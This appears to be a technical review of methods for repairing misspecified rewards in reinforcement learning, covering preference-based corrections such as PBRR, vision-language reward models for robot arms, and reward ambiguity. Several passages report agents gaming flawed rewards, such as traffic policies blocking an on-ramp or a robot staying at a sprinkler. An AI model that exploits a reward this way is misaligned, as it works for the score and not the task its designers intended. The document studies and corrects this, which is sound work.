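The limit on the correction probably contributes to this, because wrong labels can't move the reward for any step by more than 1. But the same limit applies to correct labels, so a bad starting reward also keeps more of its influence.

#### Why not retrain the old reward?

If the existing reward is a neural network, an engineer could continue training it on preferences instead of adding a second network. Cao and colleagues tried this on the button task with a reward learned from demonstrations, and the agent's success rate stalled at 20%. When they froze the same reward and trained a correction to it, the success rate reached 100%.

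They traced the stall to the change of training objective. The network first learned to match demonstrations, then had to minimise the preference loss. When the objective changed, the gradient fell almost to zero, so the network stopped learning. A separate correction avoids the change because it is trained on preferences from the start. However, the diagnosis comes from one task, and a different way of retraining might have avoided the stall.

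#### People and a real robot

Cao and colleagues also collected 400 labels from five volunteers for a simulated window-opening task. The corrected reward led to faster learning and higher success than PEBBLE over five seeds. The interface showed each clip's total reward as a reference for close cases, which may have made the labels more consistent than people's unaided judgements. But in some comparisons, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy.

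The researchers trained policies in a simulator and then tested them on a physical Franka Panda arm without further training. For the two harder tasks, the starting reward only penalized the distance between the hand and a cube.

| Task | Training steps | PEBBLE success | Corrected reward success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push a cube to a target | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
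| Push a cube to a target | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up a cube and carry it to a target | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick up a cube and carry it to a target | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

The starting reward made a large difference on the hardest task and mainly saved time on the pushing task. These results show that the policies work on a real arm, but the labels came from the simulator, so they don't test whether people could correct a reward by watching the arm.

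### Repairing a reward that trains a bad policy

Cao and colleagues' starting rewards mostly led the agent in a useful direction, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider reward functions that look reasonable but train very bad policies. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also learns an additive correction, but chooses comparisons differently and uses a different loss.

The reference policy for PBRR's comparisons could be a set of simple rules, an older controller, or a policy trained to imitate a few demonstrations. The method repeats these steps:

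1. Train a policy on the existing reward plus the current correction, which is zero at first.
2. Collect k runs from this policy and k from the reference policy.
3. Ask for a preference on each of the k² pairs that contain one run of each kind.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier ones, and train a fresh correction network on the whole set.

If the trained policy exploits an error in the reward, its runs score well but look worse than the reference runs, so the labels reveal the error.

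#### Lower one score or raise the other?

Suppose people prefer a run that finishes a race to one that loops around the track without finishing, but the existing reward gives finishing a return of 6 and looping a return of 10. To rank finishing higher, the correction has to change the gap by more than 4. It can raise the return for finishing, lower the return for looping, or do both. The preference loss depends only on the gap, so it doesn't favour any of these options.

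PBRR's loss adds two penalties to the preference loss. In both, g is the total correction over a run, discounted like any other return.

- **The preference loss** covers all pairs and pushes the corrected reward to agree with the labels.
- **The penalty on correctly ranked pairs** is the average of g² for the first run plus g² for the second. It applies when the existing reward already ranks the pair as the person did, and it discourages changing either score.
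- **The penalty on wrongly ranked pairs** is the average of g² for the preferred run only. The correction can lower the other run's score without any penalty.

The table shows the racetrack example, with corrections that all leave finishing 1 point ahead.

| Correction | Looping | Finishing | Preference loss | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 4.02 | 0 |
| Raise finishing by 5 | 10 | 11 | 0.31 | 25 |
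| Raise finishing and lower looping by 2.5 each | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0.31 | 6.25 |
| Lower looping by 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.31 | 0 |

Lowering the score for looping has the smallest total loss. This can help if there is also a faster route to the finish that neither policy has tried and that the existing reward scores at 8. If the correction lowers the score for looping to 5, the faster route has the highest score, so the agent takes it in the next round. If the correction instead raises the score for finishing to 11, the agent copies the reference policy's route and never tries the faster one.

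Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, in some cases with n choices, PBRR can find the best policy after one comparison, while random comparisons would take n/2 on average. They also give an example where PBRR stops too early. Suppose a third route to the finish is the best of all, but the existing reward scores it at 7. The agent takes the route that scores 8, and people prefer it to the reference run. The existing reward already ranked that pair correctly, so the correction stays the same and the agent never tries the best route.

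The preference for lowering scores reflects an assumption that the existing reward's errors are mostly rewards that are too high. Designers often create such errors by overlooking how small rewards add up or by failing to foresee a way to exploit a bug. Shang and colleagues give some theoretical support for worrying more about these errors. In their analysis of language-model training, an output that wrongly scores below the starting average usually does no harm, because training moves away from it anyway. The exception is when that output is the best one. An output that wrongly scores too high, however, can slow training.

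Their analysis treats each output as a single choice. In a task with many steps, a bad run and the best run may share steps, so lowering one run's score could also lower the other's.

PBRR doesn't require the existing reward to be too optimistic. Both penalties start with a weight of 10, which the method divides by the number of pairs that the existing reward ranks correctly. As these pairs accumulate, the penalties weaken and the labels have more influence.

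The penalty on correctly ranked pairs also assumes that a correct ranking means correct rewards. But a reward function can rank a pair correctly for the wrong reason. For example, it might prefer a run in which the arm opens the door, partly because it gives a bonus for pulling hard on the handle. The penalty would then tend to preserve the bonus until labels on other pairs showed that it was wrong.

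### Testing the repair on reward hacking

Three of the four environments used to test PBRR originally come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The paper introduced nine flawed proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right measurements the wrong weights, some used a different measurement for the same idea, and one measured only part of the road.

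For five of the nine proxies, Pan and colleagues found that the true return fell as they made the agent's neural network larger. In four of the five, the fall was sudden. On a simulated highway, for example, the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp. This let the many cars already on the highway keep their speed, while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. A corrected reward that works for a weak agent may therefore fail for a stronger one.

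Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used later versions of these environments from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues had rewarded the agent for reducing health risk and judged it by the cost of treatment, while the later version rewards it for saving money and judges it by health. The later set also replaces the Atari game with a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes.

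The true returns below are the medians that Laidlaw and colleagues measured. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained for less time and rearranged the gridworld to make it harder, so their values differ.

| Environment | Flaw in the existing reward | Resulting behaviour | True return, trained on existing reward | True return, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | −29.57 | −2.65 |
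| Glucose control | Rewards low treatment costs | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed | Blocks the on-ramp | −57,380 | −930 |
| Tomato gridworld | Pays the robot for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 2.35 | 8.54 |

#### Results and comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five other methods. Two learned a reward from scratch using preferences. Cao and colleagues' method and a variant of it learned corrections to the existing reward. The fifth kept the existing reward unchanged but penalised the agent for behaving differently from the reference policy.

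This last method, which Laidlaw and colleagues developed, can prevent reward hacking without any labels, but it can also limit how much the agent improves. In their pandemic experiments, the best version raised the true return only from the starting policy's −12.26 to −10.24, when −2.65 was possible. In traffic and glucose control, it achieved more than four fifths of the possible improvement. Those results used the penalty strength that gave the highest true return, which an engineer couldn't identify without knowing the true reward.

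In the main experiments, with three seeds, PBRR outperformed all five other methods after two updates in every environment except traffic, where it matched learning from scratch. By the end, it matched or outperformed every other method in every environment, and its policies were better than the reference policies. Several of the other methods repeatedly improved and then got worse as more labels arrived. This would be a serious problem in practice, because without the true reward an engineer can't easily tell which version to keep.

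Three seeds are few for such unstable methods, so the researchers later ran six more for PBRR and the four methods that learn from preferences. PBRR was significantly better than each of them in at least one round in every environment except traffic. None was significantly better than PBRR after the first labels arrived. Requiring a significant lead in only one round is a lenient test, because each round is another chance to pass, but the averages also consistently favoured PBRR.

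The gridworld shows how the other methods failed. Cao and colleagues' method compared only runs from a policy that headed for the sprinkler. Some runs watered more tomatoes on the way, so the labels raised the reward for those tomatoes. The agent kept returning to the same area and never explored the tomatoes at the top of the grid. PBRR's reference policy watered tomatoes elsewhere, so its comparisons showed that the sprinkler was a bad place to stay.

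Learning the reward from scratch failed differently. After 1,800 labels, the reward model had learned that entering a square with a tomato was good, but not that only the first visit counts, so the robot stayed at one tomato forever. This confusion of means and ends can also leave an agent waiting at the top of a ladder.

#### Which parts of PBRR matter

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced PBRR's loss with the ordinary preference loss, results became less stable and average returns fell in all four environments. In the gridworld, the ordinary loss raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy watered, and the agent then copied that policy instead of looking for other tomatoes. The same thing happens on the racetrack when the correction raises the score for finishing.

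Removing either of the two penalties made results worse only in the pandemic and glucose environments. The penalty on correctly ranked pairs mattered more in the pandemic environment, and the penalty on wrongly ranked pairs mattered more in the glucose environment.

The choice of comparisons also mattered. When the researchers trained the other two correction methods with PBRR's loss, they still needed more labels than PBRR in every environment except traffic.

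A random reference policy worked about as well as the original ones. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, as long as it visits different situations from the policy that exploits the reward. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used an untrained neural network as the existing reward in the gridworld, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance. They suggest learning the reward from scratch in such cases.

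Cao and colleagues had reported that their method worked well with random starting rewards. The two results may differ because Cao and colleagues used random values, which may partly average out over a clip. An untrained network gives the same wrong reward every time the agent returns to a state, so it consistently misleads the agent.

PBRR also worked with existing rewards that were not too optimistic. The glucose reward, for example, penalises good treatment for being expensive. In another test, the gridworld reward penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR eventually came close to the best possible result, but needed more labels than with the original reward.

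#### Labels from a formula

In these experiments, a program rather than a person labelled the runs, sampling each label from the Bradley-Terry formula using the true returns. The labels therefore fitted the assumption behind the loss exactly, and the errors were concentrated on pairs with similar returns. PBRR's performance fell in the gridworld when the researchers made the labels noisier, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

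Each round also used many labels: 361 in traffic and the gridworld, 1,521 in glucose control and 6,241 in the pandemic environment. At four seconds per comparison, the pandemic labels would take about seven hours per round, and judging months of lockdown policy would surely take longer than four seconds. However, the 6,241 pairs come from only 158 runs, so a person could do much less work by ranking or grading the runs and deriving the comparisons from that.

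In three environments, the program compared whole runs, because labels based on shorter clips don't account for what happens after the clip ends. The glucose runs were too long for this, at 5,760 steps, so the program compared thirds of runs. A cheap treatment that harms the patient later could therefore look better than it should.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also chose the size and learning rate of the correction networks using runs from a policy trained on the true reward. They did the same for the methods that learn from scratch, so this doesn't obviously favour PBRR. But an engineer without the true reward couldn't tune the method that way, and might get worse results.

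#### Training for longer on the repaired reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether repaired rewards could train new policies. In the three larger environments, policies trained with new seeds came close to the best possible performance. Training for longer than PBRR had during the repair gave similar results in traffic and better ones in the pandemic environment, but in glucose control the true return eventually fell.

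Longer training probably led to behaviour that the labels didn't cover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. If a project needs longer training, continuing the repair at that length, with new comparisons, would be safer.

### What the proofs guarantee

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two main results about PBRR, and each covers a different version of the method.

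The first result limits cumulative regret, the true return lost over all rounds by using the compared policies instead of the best one. Over T rounds, this regret grows at most roughly in proportion to √T, so the limit on average regret per round falls to about a tenth when the number of rounds increases a hundredfold. The limit matches that of an earlier preference-learning method up to a constant factor, so the proof doesn't show that starting from an existing reward saves labels.

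The proof assumes that a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes a version of PBRR that does not always use the reference policy. This version keeps a list of policies that could still be the best, and when the usual comparison would be too uninformative, it compares the two policies on the list that differ most in uncertain features. Finding these two policies is impractical when the reward is a neural network, so the main experiments always used the reference policy. The regret bound therefore does not cover the version tested in the traffic, glucose, pandemic and gridworld experiments.

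In a separate test of the version with the regret bound, using three random environments with six states each, regret grew more slowly than √T, as predicted. Getting this result required making the method far more confident than the theorem allows, because at the theoretical setting it might never have ruled out any policy.

The second result covers PBRR when it always uses the reference policy. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its expected true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof makes these assumptions:

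- Training finds the best policy for each corrected reward.
- The labels contain no errors. They follow the regret of each run, and the method fits the correction on that basis.
- The comparisons include every run that either policy could produce, paired with every possible run of the other.
- The corrected reward agrees with every label.
- The weights on the two penalties shrink to zero.
- All runs start in the same state, which an engineer can arrange by adding an artificial first step.

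The trained policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so under that reward none of its runs has more regret than any reference run. The corrected reward agrees with all the labels, and the labels are correct, so the same must be true under the true reward. The trained policy is therefore at least as good as the reference policy.

The experiments met only some of these conditions. Their labels contained errors and were based on total reward instead of regret, and each round sampled a limited number of runs. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing. Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is only as good as the reference policy, so a random reference policy gives almost no guarantee.

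### Choosing between the two corrections

The two methods assume different things about the errors in the existing reward. Cao and colleagues' method can fix rewards that are too high or too low, but only if a correction between −1 and 1 is enough. It works best when the existing reward already leads the agent to places where people's comparisons are informative. PBRR has no fixed limit on the size of a correction and can deal with a reward that leads the agent somewhere useless. It works best when the existing reward is too high for only a few kinds of step, and it needs a reference policy that behaves differently from the agent.

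An engineer can often tell which case applies by training once on the existing reward. If the arm moves towards the handle but operates it clumsily, the bounded correction is a reasonable choice and doesn't require a reference policy. If the arm has found a way to score well without attempting the task, comparing its runs with those of even a mediocre reference policy should expose the error sooner than comparing them with each other.

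## Adapting a pretrained model's reward to one task

A learned correction adds a number to the existing reward. When the reward is a score from a pretrained vision-language model, an engineer can instead change how the model produces the score by rewording its instruction, adding a few small layers or retraining much of the model. These models have already learned from millions of images and captions, so the engineer hopes to teach them only what is specific to the task.

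### Two ways to get a score

The older way uses a model such as CLIP, which contains one network for text and one for images. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training has pushed the embeddings of matching images and captions to point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the instruction, t, and the embedding of the current camera image, o:

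score = (t · o) / (‖t‖ ‖o‖)

If each embedding had two numbers, an instruction at (3, 4) would have a cosine similarity of 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96 with an image at (4, 3) and 0 with an image at (−4, 3). This score is available at every step, so it can supplement a sparse reward that is nearly always zero. Fu and colleagues multiply the score by 0.05 and add it to the success reward.

Newer models can also answer questions about a video. The engineer supplies the instruction and the video, and asks for a success judgement (0 or 1) or a progress score. These answers take longer to produce. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured about 0.36 seconds for a progress score, so they requested one every ten steps and reused it in between. Other researchers ask only once, at the end of a run.

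### Why the scores are wrong

During an expert's run, a good reward should rise as the task nears completion. Fu and colleagues found that the cosine score only loosely followed the progress of an arm pressing a button. They attribute such errors mainly to the difference between the model's training images and those of the robot task.

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of images from five tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The images were taken from three camera positions, and their embeddings grouped by camera position rather than by task. Instructions paired with matching images scored only slightly higher than those paired with mismatched images. If moving the camera changes the embedding more than opening a door does, the score is a poor measure of whether the door is open.

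Models that answer questions make different mistakes. *RoboReward* includes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's descriptions of the two drawer runs it misjudged. The model had scored the failed run as a success, and it reported that the gripper's fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box, although the gripper never properly grasped the handle. Its description of the successful run ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle, before the drawer opened. In a third run, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. The video ended with the monkey still in the air, but the model described it as placed and gave 5 out of 5. In all three runs, the model identified the objects correctly but got the contact or the ending wrong, and the reward depends on those details.

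*RoboReward* also measured such errors by comparing the scores of 22 models with human-checked scores for 2,831 videos. On the scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5 mini was wrong by 0.69 points on average and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. Accuracy varied greatly between robots and scenes. Gemini 3 Pro's average error was 0.28 on one group of videos and 1.79 on another, so a model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular task. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

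A reward model does more damage when it classifies an unfinished task as a success than when it misses a real success. The first error rewards the robot for something other than the task, while after the second the robot may still get the reward on another run. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to put a nut on a peg, using an unadjusted model to detect success at every step. The model often classified the task as complete while the arm was still lifting the nut. As training continued, the arm collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

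### FuRL's two small networks

FuRL, developed by Fu and colleagues, keeps the vision-language model frozen and attaches one small two-layer network to the text embedding and another to the image embedding. These networks are the only parts of the reward that FuRL trains. The new score is the cosine similarity between their outputs.

Training uses pairs of images in which one should score higher than the other. The loss for a pair is

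loss = max(0, score of worse image − score of better image + δ)

where δ is a margin, the minimum lead that the better image should have. Suppose an image from a failed run scores 0.42, an image from a successful run scores 0.40, and the margin is 0.05. The loss is 0.42 − 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.07. Training then raises the successful image's score and lowers the other until the successful one leads by 0.05, when the loss reaches zero.

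FuRL ranks three kinds of pairs:

- An image from a successful run should score higher than one from a failed run.
- Within a successful run, a later image should score higher than an earlier one.
- Before the arm has succeeded at all, FuRL compares two images from failed runs. The one that looks more like a picture of the finished task should score higher.

For the pairs of failures, FuRL measures similarity by the distance between the frozen model's image embeddings. This measure can have the same faults as the original score, but FuRL uses it only until the first success. The pairs of successes and failures are also imperfect, because every image from a successful run counts as better, including the first few, which may look just like the start of a failed run. The pairs from within a successful run partly correct this by lowering the scores of early images.

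#### A second agent to find the first success

The two most informative kinds of pairs require a successful run, but a misleading score can prevent the arm from ever succeeding, as it did on the door task.

FuRL therefore trains a second agent on the success reward alone. The two agents take turns controlling the arm within each run, switching after a random number of steps. When the first agent gets stuck, the second can move the arm somewhere else because it doesn't learn from the misleading score. Both learn from all the steps they collect. Once they have collected 2,500 images from successful runs, the first agent continues alone.

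#### What each part contributed

Fu and colleagues tested FuRL on ten Meta-World tasks, with a million steps of training and five seeds per task. The combined rewards used LIV, a pretrained model designed for robot control.

| Training method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Model's score alone | 0% |
| Sparse success reward alone | 37% |
| Sparse reward plus unadjusted score | 28% |
| The same, plus the second agent | 54% |
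| The same, plus alignment after the first success | 70% |
| The same, plus alignment from the start using a goal picture | 76% |

The arm performed worse with the unadjusted score added to the sparse reward than with the sparse reward alone. On the door task, success fell from 50% to 0%. Adding the second agent raised it to 80%, and adding alignment as well raised it to 100%. The benefit of alignment was clearest when the arm had to push an object to a target, where success was 0% with every method that lacked alignment and 80% with full FuRL.

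The second agent accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement from 28% to 76%. Alignment also depends on the second agent. When Fu and colleagues kept alignment but removed that agent, the arm failed completely on the door and button tasks.

The success rate stayed at 0% with every method on two tasks: inserting a peg, and picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Both require the arm to grasp an object and move it to a target, so neither agent had a successful attempt to learn from.

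The advantage was smaller when the goal moved between runs. Average success was 50% with the sparse reward, 57% with the second agent and 65% with full FuRL. The standard deviations were 5 to 8 points, so alignment's contribution is much less certain in this setting.

In another test, Fu and colleagues removed the pretrained embeddings. The agent performed worse than with full FuRL but better than with the sparse reward. Some of the benefit therefore comes from learning to rank images by success, which doesn't require a model that encodes the instruction's meaning.

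#### Speeding up a task that is already specified

FuRL needs an existing, correct success signal to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. In Meta-World, the simulator provides this signal. Any gaps in it carry over to the corrected score, so FuRL is more useful for speeding up learning than for specifying the task. An engineer with a door sensor and an arm that learns too slowly could use FuRL, but one who can't detect an open door would need another method first.

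Even a correctly ranked score can draw the arm away from its task if its weight is too large. At FuRL's weight of 0.05, an image score near 1 would add as much reward per step as the bonus that left the arm hovering by the door handle. Fu and colleagues found that larger weights usually worsened results, while smaller ones could make learning slow or erratic.

### Ignoring low scores

FuRL's ranking loss trains the networks to score the better of two images higher, but not to indicate whether either is good. Zhou and colleagues found that FuRL's scores stayed negative throughout an expert's run on the button task. They also point out that vision-language models often give small positive scores to irrelevant movements, and an agent can accumulate these scores instead of doing the task.

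Their system, MARVL, includes a threshold to prevent this. It records the scores from the first 10,000 steps, when the arm has learned little, and uses a chosen quantile of them as the threshold θ. It then converts each score to

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(score − θ)))

where κ sets how sharply the reward rises around the threshold. With θ = 0.30 and κ = 40, a score of 0.25 becomes a reward of 0.12 and a score of 0.35 becomes 0.88. The raw scores differ by a factor of 1.4 and the rewards by a factor of about 7.

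The conversion needs no labels, but it preserves the order of the scores. If a closed drawer scores higher than an open one before the conversion, it still will afterwards.

MARVL therefore also changes the scores. It retrains the image network on 500 Meta-World pictures from several cameras, so that one part of the embedding describes the scene and another the camera position. In training, it combines the scene part of one picture with the camera part of another and tries to reconstruct the scene from the second picture's viewpoint. The reward uses only the scene part.

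It also splits each task into stages and, within each stage, shrinks any change in the embedding that doesn't point from the starting picture towards the target picture. On eight Meta-World tasks, the complete system outperformed FuRL and roughly matched the benchmark's handwritten reward. The engineer has to collect a target picture for each stage or generate one with an image model.

### Training a model to score many robot tasks

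FuRL and MARVL need new training for each task. *RoboReward* and *Large Reward Models* instead train a vision-language model on many robot tasks, in the hope that it will score new tasks correctly. Both start from Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba.

#### Failures made from successes

Public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and a model can't learn to recognise failure from those alone. *RoboReward* creates failures by changing a video's instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for its original instruction, partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf", and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". It also cuts successful videos short, before the task is finished. Language models write the new instructions, and GPT-5 mini checks the resulting scores. Together with the successful demonstrations and human-scored runs,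 this gave 45,072 training examples.

The training updated the language part of Qwen3-VL and the layers that connect it to the vision part, which stayed frozen. This reduced the average error of the 8-billion-parameter version from 0.89 to 0.67 points, slightly below GPT-5 mini's, and reduced the 4-billion-parameter version's from 1.03 to 0.85. When the researchers left out the artificial failures and trained the smaller version mostly on successes, its error rose to 1.45, which was worse than with no training.

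The researchers then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the model's training data. The table shows success over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Person judging each run | 75% | 90% |

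On the drawer task, the gap between RoboReward and a person is only two runs out of 20. RoboReward's improvement over Gemini is much larger, and RoboReward was also the more accurate of the two models on the videos. In earlier simulations, the researchers found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy it trained. Models trained to give progress scores also led to much better policies in those simulations than models trained only to judge success.

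#### Low-rank adapters

Wu and colleagues changed fewer weights by using LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves a large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

adapted matrix = W + BA

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, only the 131,072 numbers in A and B need training, which is less than 1% of the number in W.

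The training data came from 24 datasets of robots and people handling objects. Wu and colleagues took 11 evenly spaced images from each run and labelled them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This requires no human labels, but it treats time as progress, so the label rises even when the robot pauses. They also assumed that each run ends in success, so the method provides no examples of a robot that works for a long time and achieves nothing.

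The researchers trained three separate models to compare two images, estimate progress, and judge whether the task is complete. They trained only the adapters in the comparison and completion models. In the progress model, they also retrained the vision part and its connection to the language part.

On test images, the average progress error fell from 0.38 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The completion adapter raised accuracy only from 69.2% to 69.4%. Qwen3-VL may already have recognised completed tasks about as well as it could learn to from this training data.

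In the ManiSkill3 simulator, a policy that already succeeded 55.6% of the time reached 58.9% after training on the adapted progress score. Training on the unadjusted score gave 54.4%, and the simulator's own reward gave 60.7%. Each result comes from one training run, with a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 points over repeated evaluations, so the improvement may be partly chance. Adding the three models' outputs gave only 55.3%.

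The results on physical robots are clearer. Wu and colleagues recorded 60 runs per task from an existing policy, scored them, and trained the policy to imitate the best ones. The table shows success over 60 trials.

| Task | Before | With unadjusted scores | With adapted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
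| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The unadjusted scores were good enough for the tissue task but made the policy much worse at opening the drawer. The adapted scores improved the policy on all four tasks. Choosing runs to imitate may be a less demanding test of the scores than reinforcement learning, because the policy copies existing runs and doesn't search for new ways to score well.

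#### How far they transfer

Other groups got poor results from RoboReward in simulators. When Wu and colleagues used its larger model in ManiSkill3, success fell from 55.6% to 53.4%. Gumbsch and colleagues tried it on four Meta-World tasks, where it failed to train a useful policy. Both groups were comparing it with their own methods. RoboReward was also trained on videos of real robots, and simulated images may have differed too much from them. Even so, a model trained on tens of thousands of examples can fail on a particular task, so an engineer should test it on that task first.

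### Changing only the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues leave every weight unchanged and rewrite the instruction. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs three demonstrations of a simulated task or ten on a real robot, with a label at each step that shows whether the task is complete. It cuts each demonstration off at every step, so a demonstration of 100 steps provides 100 clips. It then repeats the following steps 100 times:

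1. Qwen3-VL judges every clip using the current instruction.
2. A second vision-language model receives the error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that Qwen3-VL misjudged. It writes a new instruction.
3. Qwen3-VL judges the clips again, and the method keeps the new instruction if it scores higher.

The score for an instruction is

share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

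Because recognising finished clips has a weight of only 0.01, the score depends almost entirely on avoiding false successes. In a task where a robot arm has to pick up a can and place it in a container, Qwen3-VL with the original instruction labelled all the finished clips as successes, but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the best new instruction, it labelled none of the unfinished clips as successes and recognised 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of 1.007.

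An instruction that made the model always answer "no" would score nearly as high, at 1.000, and the search rarely recovers after finding such an instruction. Demo2Reward therefore runs ten separate searches and keeps the best result. Each search takes between 1.5 and 4 hours, but using the new instruction during training adds no overhead.

The new instructions led to better policies on both tasks that Gumbsch and colleagues tried in RoboMimic, another set of simulated tasks. These were the can task and one in which the arm had to fit a nut over a square peg. On the peg task, the model recognised only 6.7% of the finished clips with the new instruction, down from 33.3%. The policy still improved, although the false-success rate had started at only 1.4%. The clip figures may be a poor guide here, because the model judged only complete runs during training.

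On the four Meta-World tasks, the new instructions raised success by up to 40% and outperformed every other model-based reward in the comparison. On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained on a handwritten success test. This experiment covered only one task with three seeds, so it shows that the method can work on a real robot but not how often it will.

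#### Instructions that work for odd reasons

Some of the new instructions are sensible. One tells the model to check that the nut rests fully on the peg and to ignore partial placements. Others don't describe the task. One for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, and one for pulling a box with a stick calls the blue stick red. Another, for closing a box with its lid, requires the robot to have lifted the box off the table, which isn't part of the task. Policies trained with that instruction did about as well as those trained with two other instructions for the same task.

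The search fits these instructions to the model's judgements on a handful of demonstrations, so they may stop working if the camera or the scene changes. The demonstrations also contain only successful runs, so every unfinished clip shows a robot on course to succeed. The search never tests the instructions on failures that look quite different, such as a robot dropping the can behind the container. Adding a few failed runs would be an easy improvement.

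### Changing activations

Developers of language models also need to correct a reward quickly, for instance when a model scores long answers above accurate ones. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to do this using a small set of labelled examples, without changing the model's weights. The method works for answers about text or images.

The method changes the outputs of attention heads, which are components that combine information from different parts of the input. It runs the model on the labelled examples and records each head's average output at the end of the prompt. A search then selects the heads whose recorded averages most improve the model's judgements. To score a new answer, the method replaces the selected heads' outputs with those averages and prompts the model to say whether the answer meets the criterion. The reward is the probability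 that the model replies "Yes".

On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two answers, the method raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 72.0% to 77.2% with up to 130 examples per category. A LoRA adapter trained on 130 examples reached 73.6%. With 12 examples, the method still reached 76.1%. However, accuracy on the hardest chat questions fell slightly, from 58.6% to 57.1%.

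The method was most effective against specific biases. To test it on a bias towards length, the researchers paired correct answers with wrong ones that GPT-4o mini had lengthened. The unadjusted model chose the correct answer only 1.4% of the time, far worse than guessing. After the researchers supplied 80 examples of this bias, it chose correctly 78.4% of the time. They expect the method to help less with mathematics, because a few examples can define a bias towards length quite well but can't cover such a broad subject.

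These tests use fixed pairs of answers, not the new ones a language model would produce in training. The method also requires access to the model's internal activations, so it can't adjust a model available only through a company's interface.

### Choosing what to change

The best starting point is a small set of labelled clips from the task, including failures and near misses. The model's errors on these clips help show which part of it to change.

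If the model reports success too early, or misses a condition that a person could put into words, rewriting the instruction is the fix that takes the least effort. It needs only a few labelled runs and works even when the weights are unavailable. The engineer should test the new instruction on clips that weren't used to find it, especially if the instruction mentions something unrelated to the task.

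A threshold suits a model that ranks the clips correctly but gives failures small positive scores. It takes almost no effort to add and works alongside any of the other changes.

If the ranking is wrong, the reward needs retraining. Small networks like FuRL's are a good choice when a reliable success signal already exists and the aim is faster learning. When only a hundred or so labelled examples are available and the model's internals are accessible, changing its activations may work better than training a LoRA adapter, though the evidence comes from a single benchmark of text answers.

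Retraining more of the model makes sense when the model misses the relevant visual detail or when one reward model has to serve many tasks. None of these systems retrained every weight of its pretrained model. *RoboReward* came closest and needed about 45,000 examples, including failures. For one robot arm and one door, putting a sensor on the door would probably be easier than retraining.

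## When several reward functions fit the evidence equally well

Most of the corrections described so far end with a single reward function, chosen because it fits the evidence. Often many others would fit just as well. Mahmud and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns from recorded drives in which the driver always stops for a pedestrian walking dogs. At least four rules explain that behaviour:

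- Stop for pedestrians.
- Stop for pedestrians who have dogs with them.
- Stop for pedestrians or dogs.
- Stop for anything, including leaves and plastic bags.

Rewards based on these rules penalise the car equally for failing to stop in the recorded situation, but they differ when a dog runs into the road alone. The driver would want the car to stop for pedestrians or dogs. A learning algorithm might instead learn to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, and the car would then not stop for the lone dog.

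*Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Differences due only to rescaling or shaping are harmless. The ambiguity is dangerous when reward functions agree in the recorded situations but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

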